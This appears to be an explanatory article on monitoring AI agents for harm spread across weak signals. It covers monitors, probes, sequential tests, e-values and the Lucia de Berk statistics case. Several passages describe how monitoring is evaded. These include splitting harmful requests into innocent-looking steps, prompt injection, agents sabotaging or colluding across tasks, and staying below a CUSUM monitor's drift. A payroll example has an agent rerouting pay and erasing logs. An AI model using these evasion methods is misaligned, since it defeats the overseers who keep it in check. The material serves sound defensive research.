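# Detecting harm spread across many weak signals

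## What does it mean for harm to be spread across weak signals?

An AI system can take part in a theft, a fraud or an attack without producing any single message or action that would justify an alarm. Each message or action is then at most a weak signal. A red flag, such as a request for bomb-making instructions, is a single observation that is strong evidence of harm on its own. Detecting harm that raises no red flag requires judging the messages and actions together.

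Many common safeguards judge each signal separately. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), which examines how a European code of practice applies to AI systems that act on their own, argues that content filters and refusals work best against a single harmful request and far less well when harm emerges over a long sequence of actions or across several systems. In its example, an attacker hijacks an AI personal-finance adviser. Each exchange may still be helpful, but over time the adviser's choice of what to stress can steer the customer's decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also lists breaking a request into smaller steps among the known ways around current safeguards.

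### An agent with access to payroll

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes an agent as essentially a language model run in a loop. At each step the model reads the conversation so far and produces either text or a tool call, which is an instruction to another program, such as to send an email or edit a record. The program's result is added to the conversation, and the loop repeats. The full record of messages, tool calls and results on one task is a run, which papers also call a trajectory or a trace. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that an agent pursues its goals with little or no human oversight, which is the reason for having a second system watch it.

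Suppose a mid-sized company has an office agent that can edit the payroll system and its settings. One Tuesday, while an employee named Dana Ortiz is on leave, the agent makes six changes.

| Time | Change | Reason on file | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:10 | New bank account for Ortiz | Employee has switched banks | Her pay goes elsewhere |
| 10:25 | New address for her payslip emails | Old mailbox is closing | She gets no notice |
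| 11:40 | Limit for second approval of one-off payments rises from $2,000 to $5,000 | Backlog in finance | One person's approval is enough |
| 14:05 | One-off payment of $4,800 to Ortiz | Late travel claim | The extra money |
| 15:30 | Payroll runs tonight instead of Friday | Bank holiday | The money leaves before she is back |
| 17:50 | Payroll change log kept for one day instead of 90 | Storage clean-up | The record disappears |

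Ortiz did not ask for any of this. By midnight, her salary and another $4,800 have gone to a stranger's account, and a day later the log that would show how it happened is empty. Yet every reason on file is one payroll clerks hear all the time.

### Monitors, guard models and probes

A monitor is a separate system that reads an AI system's inputs, outputs, actions or internal states and scores how suspicious they are. Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor by its view (the part of the run it reads), its cadence (when it gives a score) and the function that produces the score. In the payroll case, a monitor whose view is one action at a time gets "log retention set to one day, storage clean-up" and nothing about Ortiz. A monitor that reads the whole day has all six changes in its input, though it may still fail to connect them. A stateful monitor falls between these two, because it reads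 a little at a time but carries forward some information, such as a running total or a short summary.

Monitors also differ in how they are built. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) uses "text monitor" to mean a second language model that reads the text going into and out of the first. Developers train guard models, a specialized kind of text monitor, to label text as safe or unsafe under a written policy. Guard models are often limited to the categories in that policy, and a policy that covers weapons and fraud may well not cover reducing how long logs are kept.

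A probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's activations rather than on text. Activations are the internal numbers that the model computes as it processes each token (a word or part of a word). Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) explain in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that the model has to compute the activations anyway, so running the probe is the only extra computation. Alfano and colleagues call a probe stateless if it scores each token from the current activation alone, and stateful if it also uses earlier positions. The word "stateless" can mislead a little, because the current activation already depends on earlier text in the same conversation, though it contains no information from conversations outside the model's input.

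### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Most monitors output a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which that score triggers an alarm. For example, a monitor that rates suspicion from 1 to 10 might give two harmful runs scores of 8 and 4, and three benign runs scores of 6, 3 and 2. With a threshold of 7, it flags one of the two harmful runs and none of the benign ones, so its true positive rate is 50% and its false positive rate is 0%. If the threshold is lowered to 4, the same monitor flags both harmful runs and one of the three benign runs, which raises the rates to 100% and 33%.

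AUROC, which some papers call AUC, evaluates a monitor's scores without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that the monitor scores a random harmful case above a random benign one. The example has six pairs of a harmful and a benign run. The harmful run with score 8 scored higher than all three benign runs, and the one with score 4 scored higher than two of them, so the AUROC is five out of six, or 0.83. A monitor that guessed at random would get 0.5, and a perfect one would get 1.

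None of these figures depends on how common harm is, but in practice that strongly affects what share of alarms are real. The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful, before considering any evidence. Suppose a company has 10,000 runs a month and 10 of them are harmful, a base rate of 0.1%. A monitor with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% will catch 9 of the 10. It will also flag about 500 harmless runs, so fewer than 2 alarms in 100 will be real. If the same monitor is run on a test set in which half the runs are harmful, about 95 alarms in 100 will be real.

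Pramod and colleagues also note that misuse is rare in the world but not in a benchmark built to study it, so they measure the share of harmful runs a monitor catches while flagging at most 10% of benign ones. Alfano and colleagues set their probe's threshold to flag at most 5% of benign validation traces. Both limits would still be high for a busy service.

Base rates also rule out lowering the threshold until weak signals trigger an alert. A monitor sensitive enough to flag Ortiz's new bank account will flag every new bank account in the company, and nearly all of those belong to people who have switched banks.

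### Accumulating, conjunctive and diluted

People use "the signs were there, but scattered" for at least three situations. The payroll case can illustrate each of them, with small alterations.

Suppose that none of the six changes has a ticket number, the reference that staff are meant to attach to a request. Ticket numbers are missing from 10% of honest changes and 30% of dishonest ones. One missing number is very little evidence of dishonesty, since honest changes are so much more numerous. Six on the same day are stronger evidence, unless they have a shared innocent cause, such as a ticket system that was down. This is a case of accumulating evidence, where each weak signal is somewhat more common in harmful cases, here by a likelihood ratio of three. A monitor can detect the pattern by keeping a running score, which requires memory but no knowledge of payroll.

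Suppose instead that every change has a valid-looking ticket, and that the agent makes these same six kinds of change on most days, for unrelated people and purposes, so each is just as common on days when it does nothing harmful. A running score would then have no evidence to add up. The sign of harm on Tuesday is how the changes relate to each other: the account, the mailbox and the payment all concern one absent employee, the new approval limit is just above the payment, and the log expires before she returns. This is conjunctive harm, which shows only in a combination of changes, each of which may carry no evidence on its own. A monitor has to link related changes and assess their combined effect, because examining them one at a time, however carefully, will not reveal the harm.

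Hu and Wang (2026), in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, give a formal version. Let x₁, …, x_K be the pieces, v(xᵢ) what the monitor gets to read of piece i, and C(x₁, …, x_K) the object that the pieces form together. Let h be 1 for something harmful and 0 for something benign. An attack is "locally benign" if

h(v(xᵢ)) = 0 for every i, and h(C(x₁, …, x_K)) = 1.

For the payroll theft, C is the state of the payroll system at the end of the day, and h indicates whether that state sends money where it should not go. Splitting an attack is a weaker condition, as Hu and Wang stress, because a fragment can still contain a telltale clue. They also warn that locally benign pieces do not necessarily defeat a monitor, because the pieces can still differ statistically from ordinary traffic. For example, each change without a ticket is locally benign, but a monitor that counts such changes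 could catch them. In the hard version of conjunctive harm, that statistical difference is also absent.

One way to tell the two apart is to imagine that six different employees each made one of the six changes. The tickets would still be missing, so the evidence would still accumulate. But in the version with perfect tickets there would no longer be a theft, because no set of changes would move one person's money and hide the fact.

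A diluted signal is a different kind of problem from the other two, but it is easy to mistake for them because it also gives a bad day an unremarkable score. Suppose the reason on file for the log change is "remove before audit", which would be a strong warning sign to anyone who read it. The agent performed 3,000 actions that day. If a monitor scores this one at 0.95 and every other action at 0.02, the average for the day is 0.0203, compared with 0.0200 for a clean day. The aggregation rule (the formula that turns many scores into one) has averaged away a strong signal. Kramár and colleagues use the phrase "dilution of the signal" for cases where harmful content fills only a small portion of a long input. One of their probe designs addresses this by using the highest-scoring tokens instead of a weighted average over all of them.

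Taking the maximum score would catch the audit remark but not the missing tickets, where the highest of the six scores is still low. A running sum would help with the missing tickets but not the audit remark, because the day with the remark totals about 61 and a clean day with 3,100 actions totals 62. Widening the view, which conjunctive harm requires, makes dilution worse because most of what it adds is harmless. Anyone who finds that a monitor has missed a scattered case therefore has to work out which kind of miss it was before changing anything. Real cases can mix these kinds. For example, a thief might leave two tickets blank and also depend on nobody comparing the payment with the approval limit.

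Harm spread across weak signals is also hard to detect in time. Pramod and colleagues credit a monitor only if its first alarm falls between when the agent first commits to anything harmful and the action that completes the goal. In the payroll case, that window runs from the new bank account at 09:10 to the payment run that night. An alarm at 09:10 would rest on almost no evidence, while an alarm on Wednesday would be well founded but too late to help Ortiz. When evidence builds up slowly, the alarm comes closer to the end of the window, which is fixed by the time of the payment run.

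### Misuse, sabotage and collusion

The agent could be obeying a thief, pursuing its own goal, or doing one part of something that several agents bring about. The six changes would look the same in each case, but a monitor would have to join different records.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines misuse as a user intentionally instructing an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. The adversary is a person, in this case a dishonest clerk. The agent would probably refuse if the clerk told it to rob Ortiz and wipe the log, so the clerk asks for the changes one at a time. Splitting a harmful task into requests that each look harmless is called decomposition. The clerk can also spread the six requests across several conversations or accounts. An outsider without an account can still direct the agent by hiding instructions in an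 email that it will read, a technique known as prompt injection.

In sabotage, the harm originates with the agent. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) limits the term to cases in which a model autonomously exploits, manipulates or tampers with an organization's systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of future catastrophe. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test suite for misbehaving agents, defines it more broadly as any case in which an agent corrupts evaluation, analysis or operational workflows for self-interested purposes. A payroll theft that an agent committed for its own ends would meet the second definition but almost certainly not the first.

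Scheming is narrower in another way because it requires concealment. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) defines it as "covertly pursuing misaligned goals", meaning goals that conflict with what people intended. Goals are hard to observe, so OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, on the same joint project, uses covert actions as a stand-in and defines them as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information. Redirecting Ortiz's payslips would count as a covert action if the agent did it to keep her from noticing.

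An agent that expects someone to be watching has the same reason as the clerk to keep each step small. It can also spread the steps more widely, because one model may work on hundreds of unrelated tasks. Anthropic describes a model that slightly misrepresents research results across many tasks, until the errors compound and people trust a safeguard that the model later exploits. Each run would contain little evidence of this. The same report distinguishes such coherent goals, which a model pursues across very different situations, from context-dependent goals, which appear only in a narrow set of interactions. Comparing runs should help more against coherent goals, since a goal that appears only once leaves little to compare.

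Collusion spreads the pieces of a harm across several agents' records. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses the term for unwanted cooperation between AI systems. Economists and lawyers usually mean secretive cooperation at a third party's expense, which they call explicit if the parties communicate and tacit if they do not. The ideas of secrecy and communication apply only loosely to AI agents, because simple systems may have nothing that could be called intent, and agents can coordinate through channels that people would not recognize as communication.

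If the six payroll changes are split among six agents, one for the staff directory, one for payments, one for storage and so on, each agent's run contains a single routine edit. The agents might be following a shared plan, or they might have learned, under pressure to close tickets quickly, to approve one another's requests without checking them, in which case a thief only needs to submit the requests. Either way, each agent's monitor would cover only one change, and the full set would exist only in the payroll system.

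## How should weak evidence be added up?

A reviewer can use Bayes' rule to work out how much suspicion the six payroll changes justify together. The rule is simplest when stated in odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25.

Write H for "the run is harmful", B for "the run is benign" and E for the evidence. By the definition of conditional probability, P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E), and the same holds with B in place of H. Dividing one equation by the other cancels P(E):

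P(H | E) / P(B | E) = [P(H) / P(B)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | B)]

In words, the posterior odds (after seeing the evidence) equal the prior odds (before seeing it) times the likelihood ratio. Now suppose that E consists of n signals that are independent among harmful runs and also independent among benign runs. Each probability of E is then a product of n probabilities, and the likelihood ratio splits into one ratio per signal:

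posterior odds = prior odds × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log L₁ + log L₂ + … + log Lₙ

A likelihood ratio above 1 raises the sum, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged. This justifies keeping a running score, provided that the score adds up log likelihood ratios. The same justification doesn't apply to adding up suspicion ratings from 1 to 10.

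### Six weak signals and one red flag

In the payroll case, ticket numbers were missing from 10% of honest changes and 30% of dishonest ones. If the second figure were 40%, each missing number would have a likelihood ratio of 4. If one run in 10,000 is harmful, the prior odds of harm are 1 to 9,999. Six independent missing numbers in one run would multiply those odds by 4⁶, or 4,096, giving posterior odds of 0.41 and a probability of about 29%. A single red flag with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 would give odds of 0.10 and a probability of about 9%. A reviewer who opens only the runs with a red flag would therefore skip the run that is more likely to be harmful.

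The absence of a suspicious signal is also evidence. A ticket number is present on 60% of dishonest changes and 90% of honest ones, so a missing number has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favor of harm, and a present one has a ratio of two thirds. Suppose an agent makes 100 changes and 10 of them lack a number, which is exactly the honest rate. Multiplying the ratios for those 10 alone gives more than a million in favor of harm. Including the other 90 brings the total down to about one in seven billion. A monitor that records only suspicious events will therefore make an honest agent look harmful if the run is long enough.

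### When signals are not independent

The 29% depends on the six missing numbers being independent, but a single outage of the ticket system would make all six disappear at once. Suppose such outages happen on one day in a thousand. The probability of six missing numbers is then about 0.0010 on an honest day, nearly all of it from outages, and about 0.0051 on a dishonest day. The ratio of the two probabilities falls from 4,096 to about 5, so the six signals together are little stronger evidence than one. If outages happen on one day in a hundred, the ratio is 1.4.

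The exact rule for two signals covers this case, because it takes the second ratio given the first signal:

L(E₁ and E₂) = L(E₁) × L(E₂ given E₁)

Once an outage is the likely explanation for the first few missing ticket numbers, another missing number adds almost no evidence. A monitor can often check for the shared cause directly. If other employees' changes from that day have ticket numbers, there was no outage, and the ratio goes back up.

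Dependence between signals can also provide evidence when each signal alone provides none, as in conjunctive harm. For example, a new bank account and a shorter log retention period might each occur in 10% of benign runs and 10% of harmful runs, but occur independently in benign runs and always together in harmful ones.

| What the run contains | Benign runs | Harmful runs | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
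| Both cues | 1% | 10% | 10 |
| Exactly one cue | 18% | 0% | 0 |
| Neither cue | 81% | 90% | 1.1 |

Each of the two cues has a likelihood ratio of 1 by itself. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so a monitor that adds the cues' separate log scores gives every run the same total. No threshold or choice of weights will fix that, so the monitor has to score the two cues together.

A ratio of 10 is still small against a base rate of one in 10,000, but the ratio grows quickly with the number of cues. If six cues behave this way, the ratio for all six together is 100,000, and the probability of harm rises to about 91%. It is hard to know which combinations to score, because 1,000 such cues form 499,500 pairs, and about 5,000 of those pairs will occur together by chance in an ordinary benign run. Someone has to specify the dangerous combinations beforehand, as safety engineers do with fault trees (diagrams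 of which failures together cause an accident), or learn them from a lot of data.

### Wald's test: deciding while the evidence arrives

So far, all the evidence has been collected before anyone weighed it. Payroll has to decide sooner. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test for such decisions in the 1940s, originally for quality control in factories.

1. State the two hypotheses as probabilities. Here, 10% of changes lack a ticket number if the agent is honest and 40% if it is not.
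2. Choose the error rates. Let the false positive rate α be 0.001 and the share of harmful cases missed, β, be 0.1.
3. Calculate two limits. The upper one is ln((1 − β)/α) = ln 900, or about 6.8. The lower one is ln(β/(1 − α)), or about −2.3.
4. Start at zero. Add ln 4, about 1.39, for each missing number, and subtract 0.41 for each number that is present.
5. Raise an alarm if the sum reaches the upper limit, clear the agent if it reaches the lower one, and otherwise wait for the next change.

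The error rates determine the upper limit. If 90% of harmful cases and 0.1% of benign ones should end in an alarm, an alarm has to be 900 times as probable in a harmful case as in a benign one. The limits are slightly approximate because the sum usually overshoots them.

Four missing numbers in a row bring the sum to 5.5, and the fifth brings it to 6.9. In the payroll case the fifth change came at 15:30, which leaves a few hours to stop that night's payment. Most cases would take longer, because a dishonest agent in this model still supplies a number for 60% of its changes. On average the sum rises by about 0.31 per change, so it takes roughly 22 changes to reach the limit. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

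The test controls the two error rates but doesn't account for the base rate. If one run in 10,000 is harmful, only about 8% of alarms would be real. A company that wants a larger share to be real has to raise the upper limit and wait longer.

*Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* tested the method on 23,020 heart bypass admissions in Massachusetts between 2002 and 2007. The test used error rates of 0.05 and 0.10 and raised an alert when the odds of death within 30 days were at least twice what was expected. The calculation adjusted for each patient's risk, because a hospital that takes sicker patients would otherwise look dangerous. The method raised six alerts at three hospitals over 83 hospital-years, compared with five at two hospitals in the state's public reports. The results agree fairly closely, although the state's reports are only a proxy for the truth.

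### CUSUM: when the harm starts partway through

Wald's test compares an agent that was dishonest throughout with one that was honest throughout. But an agent may work honestly for weeks before someone hijacks it. If a monitor keeps adding up the evidence from every change, 100 honest changes bring the sum down to about −23, and the monitor would then raise an alarm only after about 95 more changes by the hijacked agent.

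E. S. Page's cumulative sum method, CUSUM, published in 1954, prevents an honest past from building up as credit. With ℓₜ as the log likelihood ratio of the newest observation, the score is

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ℓₜ)

and the alarm sounds when Sₜ passes a limit. The score never falls below zero, so after a hijacking it again takes about 22 changes to reach 6.8. *Risk-adjusted monitoring of surgical performance* gives its ability to detect small persistent changes as one reason for its popularity in monitoring surgeons.

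A CUSUM monitor that runs forever will eventually raise a false alarm even if the agent is honest, so the useful measure is the average time between false alarms. With a limit of ln 900, that average is at least 900 honest changes. An attacker can also exploit the reset to zero. In the payroll model, the score drifts upward only if more than about 23% of changes lack a ticket number. If an agent leaves the number off 20% of its changes, twice the honest rate, its score will keep falling back to zero. The monitor would need a second CUSUM tuned to smaller shifts to catch this agent efficiently.

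### E-values: stopping at any time

People who watch a score often stop when it looks interesting, or keep watching longer because it almost does. Ordinary significance tests lose their error-rate guarantees when this happens, and Wald's test keeps its own only if the monitor follows the test's stopping rule.

E-values remain valid however often anyone checks the data. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) defines an e-variable as a nonnegative random quantity whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. An e-value is the e-variable's value on the observed data. Here, the null hypothesis is that the run is benign. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains an e-value as the winnings of a bettor who wagers against the null hypothesis in a game that is fair if that hypothesis is true.

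The likelihood ratios for ticket numbers fit the definition. On an honest change, each $1 bet returns $4 with probability 10% and two thirds of a dollar with probability 90%, for an average of $0.40 + $0.60 = $1. A bettor who starts with $1 and stakes everything on every change has $1,024 if the first five changes all lack ticket numbers. By Ville's inequality, a theorem about fair games, the chance of ever multiplying the starting stake by 1/α is at most α, however long the game goes on. An alarm that goes off when the stake has grown 1,000-fold therefore has a false positive rate of at most 0.001 per run, even if the stopping point isn't planned in advance.

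This guarantee depends only on how often honest agents omit ticket numbers. If dishonest agents omit 25% of them instead of the assumed 40%, the winnings grow more slowly or not at all, but false alarms stay rare. If honest agents omit 15% instead of the assumed 10%, the average payoff is 1.17 and the guarantee fails.

Multiplying e-values also requires each bet to be fair given everything that came before, and an outage violates that condition. Averaging them is safe under any dependence, because the average of quantities with expected value 1 also has expected value 1. Six signals with a ratio of 4 each then give a combined ratio of 4, the same as one signal alone. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes a related result, that any method of merging p-values has to go through e-values if it allows arbitrary dependence and cannot be improved upon.

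*E-valuator* (2025) applies the idea to AI agents, but it detects runs that will end in a wrong answer rather than runs that do harm. A second model scores each step. The monitor then estimates the probability density of the whole score history among unsuccessful runs and among successful ones, and raises an alarm when the ratio of the first to the second passes a threshold. Using the whole history avoids assuming that the steps are independent, but both densities have to be estimated from past runs. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) explains that a threshold of 1/α strictly limits the false alarm rate to α. A looser threshold set from calibration data can catch more, but its guarantee may fail for some calibration samples.

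### When nobody knows what harm looks like

Likelihood ratios require a model of harmful behavior, which may not exist for a new kind of attack. A p-value, the probability that a benign case would produce a score at least as extreme as the one observed, requires only a model of benign behavior. For independent benign cases with continuous scores, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and several tests can check whether a collection of p-values departs from that pattern.

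R. A. Fisher's method combines n p-values by adding up their logarithms. It calculates −2 Σ ln pᵢ and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. The maximum method uses only the most extreme score, which has the smallest p-value, and multiplies that p-value by n because there were n chances to find one that small.

Higher criticism counts how many p-values are fairly small. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, take the idea from a story that the statistician John Tukey told his students in 1976. A young psychologist is proud that 11 of 250 tests came out significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Donoho and Jin's statistic makes the same comparison at every cut-off t up to some maximum and takes the largest result:

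HC = max over t of √n × (share of p-values at or below t − t) / √(t(1 − t))

Tukey suggested that a value of about 2 at the 5% cut-off would indicate that the tests as a whole are significant. The psychologist's 11 significant tests give a value of −0.4, and reaching 2 would have taken 20 significant tests.

Suppose a company has 10,000 independent p-values from a month of agent activity. The approximate results for three kinds of departure are as follows.

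| Departure from benign | Fisher's sum, in standard deviations above its mean | Smallest p-value × 10,000 | Higher criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every score is 0.05 standard deviations too high | 4.5 | Unremarkable | 4 |
| 20 extra p-values of 0.001 | 1.2 | Unremarkable | 6 |
| One p-value of 1 in 10 million | 0.2 | 0.001 | 32 |

Fisher's method suits many faint signals, and the maximum suits one or a few strong ones. Higher criticism is most useful between these cases, when the affected scores are too few to change the sum much and too weak to stand out individually. Its value of 32 in the last row is less impressive than it seems, because the smallest p-value alone can make the statistic very large by chance. Donoho and Jin therefore also recommend a version that leaves out p-values below 1/n.

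Their theory gives more precise boundaries for normally distributed scores. With a million scores, Fisher's method begins to fail when fewer than about 1,000 are shifted, unless the shifts are large. The maximum is as good as higher criticism when fewer than about 30 are shifted. Between those numbers, higher criticism's advantage over the maximum can be modest. If 250 of the million are shifted, higher criticism can in theory detect shifts down to about 1.7 standard deviations, and the maximum can detect shifts down to about 1.9.

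These limits also describe what happens as n grows without bound, and real samples can be too small for them to apply. In one of Donoho and Jin's examples, the signal is eventually detectable in theory, but even at 10 billion observations its expected level is below what benign data reach by chance. Higher criticism is of little use for six changes on one Tuesday. It might help a provider analyzing all its traffic, if the p-values are independent and the model of benign behavior is accurate.

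### The conviction of Lucia de Berk

A Dutch court sentenced Lucia de Berk, a pediatric nurse, to life imprisonment in 2003, after a case built largely on how many medical emergencies had occurred during her shifts. *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)* (Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong, 2010) reproduces the following numbers, which the court's statistical expert, the law psychologist Henk Elffers, used. An incident was an emergency in which a patient needed resuscitation, whether or not the patient survived.

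| | Juliana Children's Hospital | Red Cross Hospital, ward 41 | Red Cross Hospital, ward 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shifts | 1,029 | 366 | 339 |
| De Berk's shifts | 142 | 1 | 58 |
| All incidents | 8 | 5 | 14 |
| Incidents in her shifts | 8 | 1 | 5 |

Elffers assumed that every shift had the same chance of an incident, and calculated for each ward the probability that at least as many incidents would fall in her shifts as actually did. For the children's hospital this was about 1 in 9 million. He multiplied it by 27, the number of nurses on the ward, because any of them might have had such a cluster, which gave about 1 in 335,000. The two Red Cross wards gave about 1 in 73 and 1 in 14. He multiplied the three results and told the court that the probability was 1 in 342 million.

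Multiplying likelihood ratios is legitimate, because evidence of innocence has a ratio below 1 and pulls the product back down. A p-value is never above 1, so each additional ward can only make the product smaller. Meester, Collins and colleagues (2008), in *On the (ab)use of statistics*, imagine a nurse with a perfectly ordinary record in 100 wards and a p-value of about one half in each. Elffers' method would give a probability of less than one in a million million million million. Fisher's method corrects for the number of wards, and on the same three p-values it gives about 1 in 1.6 million. (Gill, Fenton and Lagnado (2021), in *Statistical Issues in Serial Killer Nurse Cases*, put this figure at one in a thousand, which does not follow from Elffers' numbers.)

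A probability of one in 1.6 million would still sound damning, so the error of combination cannot have been the main problem. Selection was a bigger one, because the cluster at the children's hospital was the reason anyone suspected de Berk, and Elffers then used the same cluster to test the suspicion. Meester and colleagues compare this with being astonished that a lottery winner lives on one's own street. The factor of 27 corrects for the number of nurses on her ward, but a similar cluster in any Dutch hospital could have started a similar case, and no calculation can settle how large a group the correction should cover. Meester and colleagues avoid the problem by discarding the children's hospital data. The Red Cross data, corrected to show that she worked three shifts on ward 41, yield a probability of 0.0038 if the wards are pooled and 0.022 if they are kept separate.

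The assumption that all nurses face the same risk was also doubtful, because some work more of the difficult shifts and some call a doctor sooner. Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong let the incident rate vary between nurses according to an exponential distribution, in which one nurse commonly has twice the rate of another. The expected number of incidents in de Berk's 201 shifts was about 3.13, and she had 14. Under this model, the probability of 14 or more is (3.13/4.13)¹⁴, or about 1 in 49.

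| Calculation | Probability of so many incidents |
|---|---|
| Three p-values multiplied | 1 in 342 million |
| All wards pooled, every nurse at equal risk | 1 in 3.8 million |
| Fisher's method on the three p-values | 1 in 1.6 million |
| Red Cross data only, wards pooled | 1 in 260 |
| All wards pooled, nurses differ in risk | 1 in 49 |
| Red Cross data only, wards separate | 1 in 45 |

The exponential distribution is itself an assumption, made without data on how much nurses really differ. Still, a range this wide shows that the original figure depended heavily on the model and little on the facts of the case.

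The data were also weak. Investigators had no formal definition of an incident, relied partly on the memories of people who knew she was the suspect, and discarded incidents outside her shifts. If they overlooked four such incidents at the children's hospital, the probability rises from one in nine million to one in 30,000. If they overlooked eight, it rises to one in 1,900.

*Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?*, a 2022 report for the Royal Statistical Society by Green, Gill and colleagues, shows how suspicion of a person can bias the evidence against them. In its invented example, deaths on a ward double for reasons unrelated to a newly hired nurse. Unbiased experts classify 10 deaths as suspicious before she arrives and 20 afterward, a difference with a p-value of 0.59. If knowing about the suspect makes the experts somewhat more likely to call the later deaths suspicious and less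 likely to call the earlier ones suspicious, the counts become 5 and 30, and the p-value falls to 0.007. A reviewer who already distrusts an agent could likewise judge its later actions more harshly, and the scores would then no longer be independent.

Even a correct p-value would not have been the probability that de Berk was innocent. Calculating that probability also requires prior odds, which the econometrician Aart de Vos tried to supply. As Meester and colleagues summarize his calculation, he began with odds of guilt of 1 in 100,000 and multiplied them by a ratio for each piece of evidence: one half because she never confessed, 50 for toxic substances in two patients, 7,000 for the incidents and 5 for a diary entry about giving in to a compulsion. This gave odds of 8.75, or a probability of guilt of about 90%, which de Vos considered too low to convict. Meester and colleagues object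 that he took the numbers "out of thin air" and assumed independence between them. Their objection is fair, but because the calculation states its assumptions, readers can see how much each one matters. Without the toxicology, for instance, the probability drops to 15%.

The case against de Berk failed in roughly this way. In 2004 an appeal court upheld her life sentence, now for seven murders and three attempted murders, and said that statistical calculation had played no part. According to Gill, Fenton and Lagnado, however, several medical experts had classified incidents as suspicious because de Berk was present. The court treated toxicological evidence about one death as proof of murder and then needed much less evidence for the others, so they all depended on that one poisoning. In April 2008 an advocate general at the Supreme Court concluded that the argument for poisoning was untenable,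 and de Berk left prison. The Supreme Court reopened the case that October. In April 2010 a court in Arnhem acquitted her. RNZ's *Dutch nurse acquitted of killings* (2010) reported that the court found no evidence of a crime in any of the ten cases.

Clusters of deaths can also be real evidence. Green and colleagues contrast de Berk with Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who may have killed as many as 250 patients. Other doctors noticed the unusual number of deaths, but a first police investigation in 1998 found too little to charge him. The police later found evidence that didn't depend on the death count: patients' wills had been altered in his favor, healthy patients had received lethal doses of sedatives, and he had falsified their records to make them look ill.

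## When is it impossible to detect harm one piece at a time?

In the payroll theft with perfect tickets, no single change looks suspicious, so a running score has nothing to add up. A monitor that reads one change at a time cannot catch the theft, however capable it is. Hu and Wang call this limit the observability boundary. A monitor can catch only what looks different from benign traffic in the data it sees. They prove a precise version of the limit and test it on attacks divided among several AI agents.

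### The limit for a single piece

In a locally benign attack, only the assembled whole is harmful, but a detector can still catch the attack if its pieces are unusual. Hu and Wang therefore add a statistical condition they call local indistinguishability.

The condition uses total variation distance (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. TV is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. An attack is ε-locally indistinguishable if, at every position, the TV between the distributions of the monitor's observations for benign and harmful pieces is at most ε.

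Suppose a payroll monitor's view contains only the kind of reason on file for each change.

| Reason on file | Benign changes | Harmful changes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's request | 60% | 57% | −3 points |
| System upkeep | 25% | 23% | −2 points |
| Backlog | 10% | 12% | +2 points |
| Deadline | 5% | 8% | +3 points |

The TV is the sum of the positive differences, 5 points or 0.05. Hu and Wang's theorem states that for any rule the monitor might use,

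true positive rate − false positive rate ≤ TV

The proof takes four steps.

1. Let φ(o) be the probability, between 0 and 1, that the monitor flags an observation o. Every possible rule has this form, including rules that involve chance.
2. The true positive rate is the sum of φ(o) × P(o | harmful) over all observations, and the false positive rate is the sum of φ(o) × P(o | benign). Their difference is the sum of φ(o) × [P(o | harmful) − P(o | benign)].
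3. Drop every observation that is more common among benign pieces. Those terms are zero or negative, so the sum cannot fall.
4. In the remaining terms, replace φ(o) with 1, its largest possible value. Again the sum cannot fall, and it now equals the TV.

In the example, the best rule flags every backlog and every deadline. It catches 20% of harmful changes and flags 15% of benign ones, a gap of exactly 5 points. If the company tolerates a false positive rate of only 5%, the theorem limits the monitor to catching at most 10% of harmful changes. The actual maximum is 8%, reached by flagging only deadlines. A larger model or more training data would not help, because the proof covers every rule.

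AUROC has a matching limit. It equals the area under a curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. At a false positive rate of u, the curve can be no higher than u + TV, and never higher than 1. The area under that ceiling gives

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − ½TV²

For a TV of 0.05, the highest possible AUROC is about 0.55, and the best rule in the example reaches 0.53. A high AUROC therefore proves that the pieces differ, but an AUROC near 0.5 doesn't prove that they are the same, because the monitor may be bad at using a difference that exists.

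The theorem concerns one piece, but a monitor usually gets many. The simplest way to use them is to flag the run if any piece triggers an alarm. Hu and Wang show that with K pieces, each with a false positive rate of α, this rule catches at most K(α + ε) of attacks and may flag up to Kα of benign runs. With six independent payroll changes and a monitor that flags deadlines, the detection rate rises from 8% to 39%, but the false positive rate also rises, from 5% to 26%. A running score uses the evidence better, but with signals this weak it would need roughly 600 changes to reach the alarm limit of the earlier Wald test. If the TV is exactly 0, every change adds zero to the score, so it never reaches the limit.

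### Testing the limit on split attacks

In Hu and Wang's test cases, a team of AI agents shares a workspace. The attacker controls three pieces of text that the agents produce, and a final agent assembles and runs them as a program that steals login credentials. In some versions each piece contains obvious clues, while in others each piece reads like part of an ordinary report.

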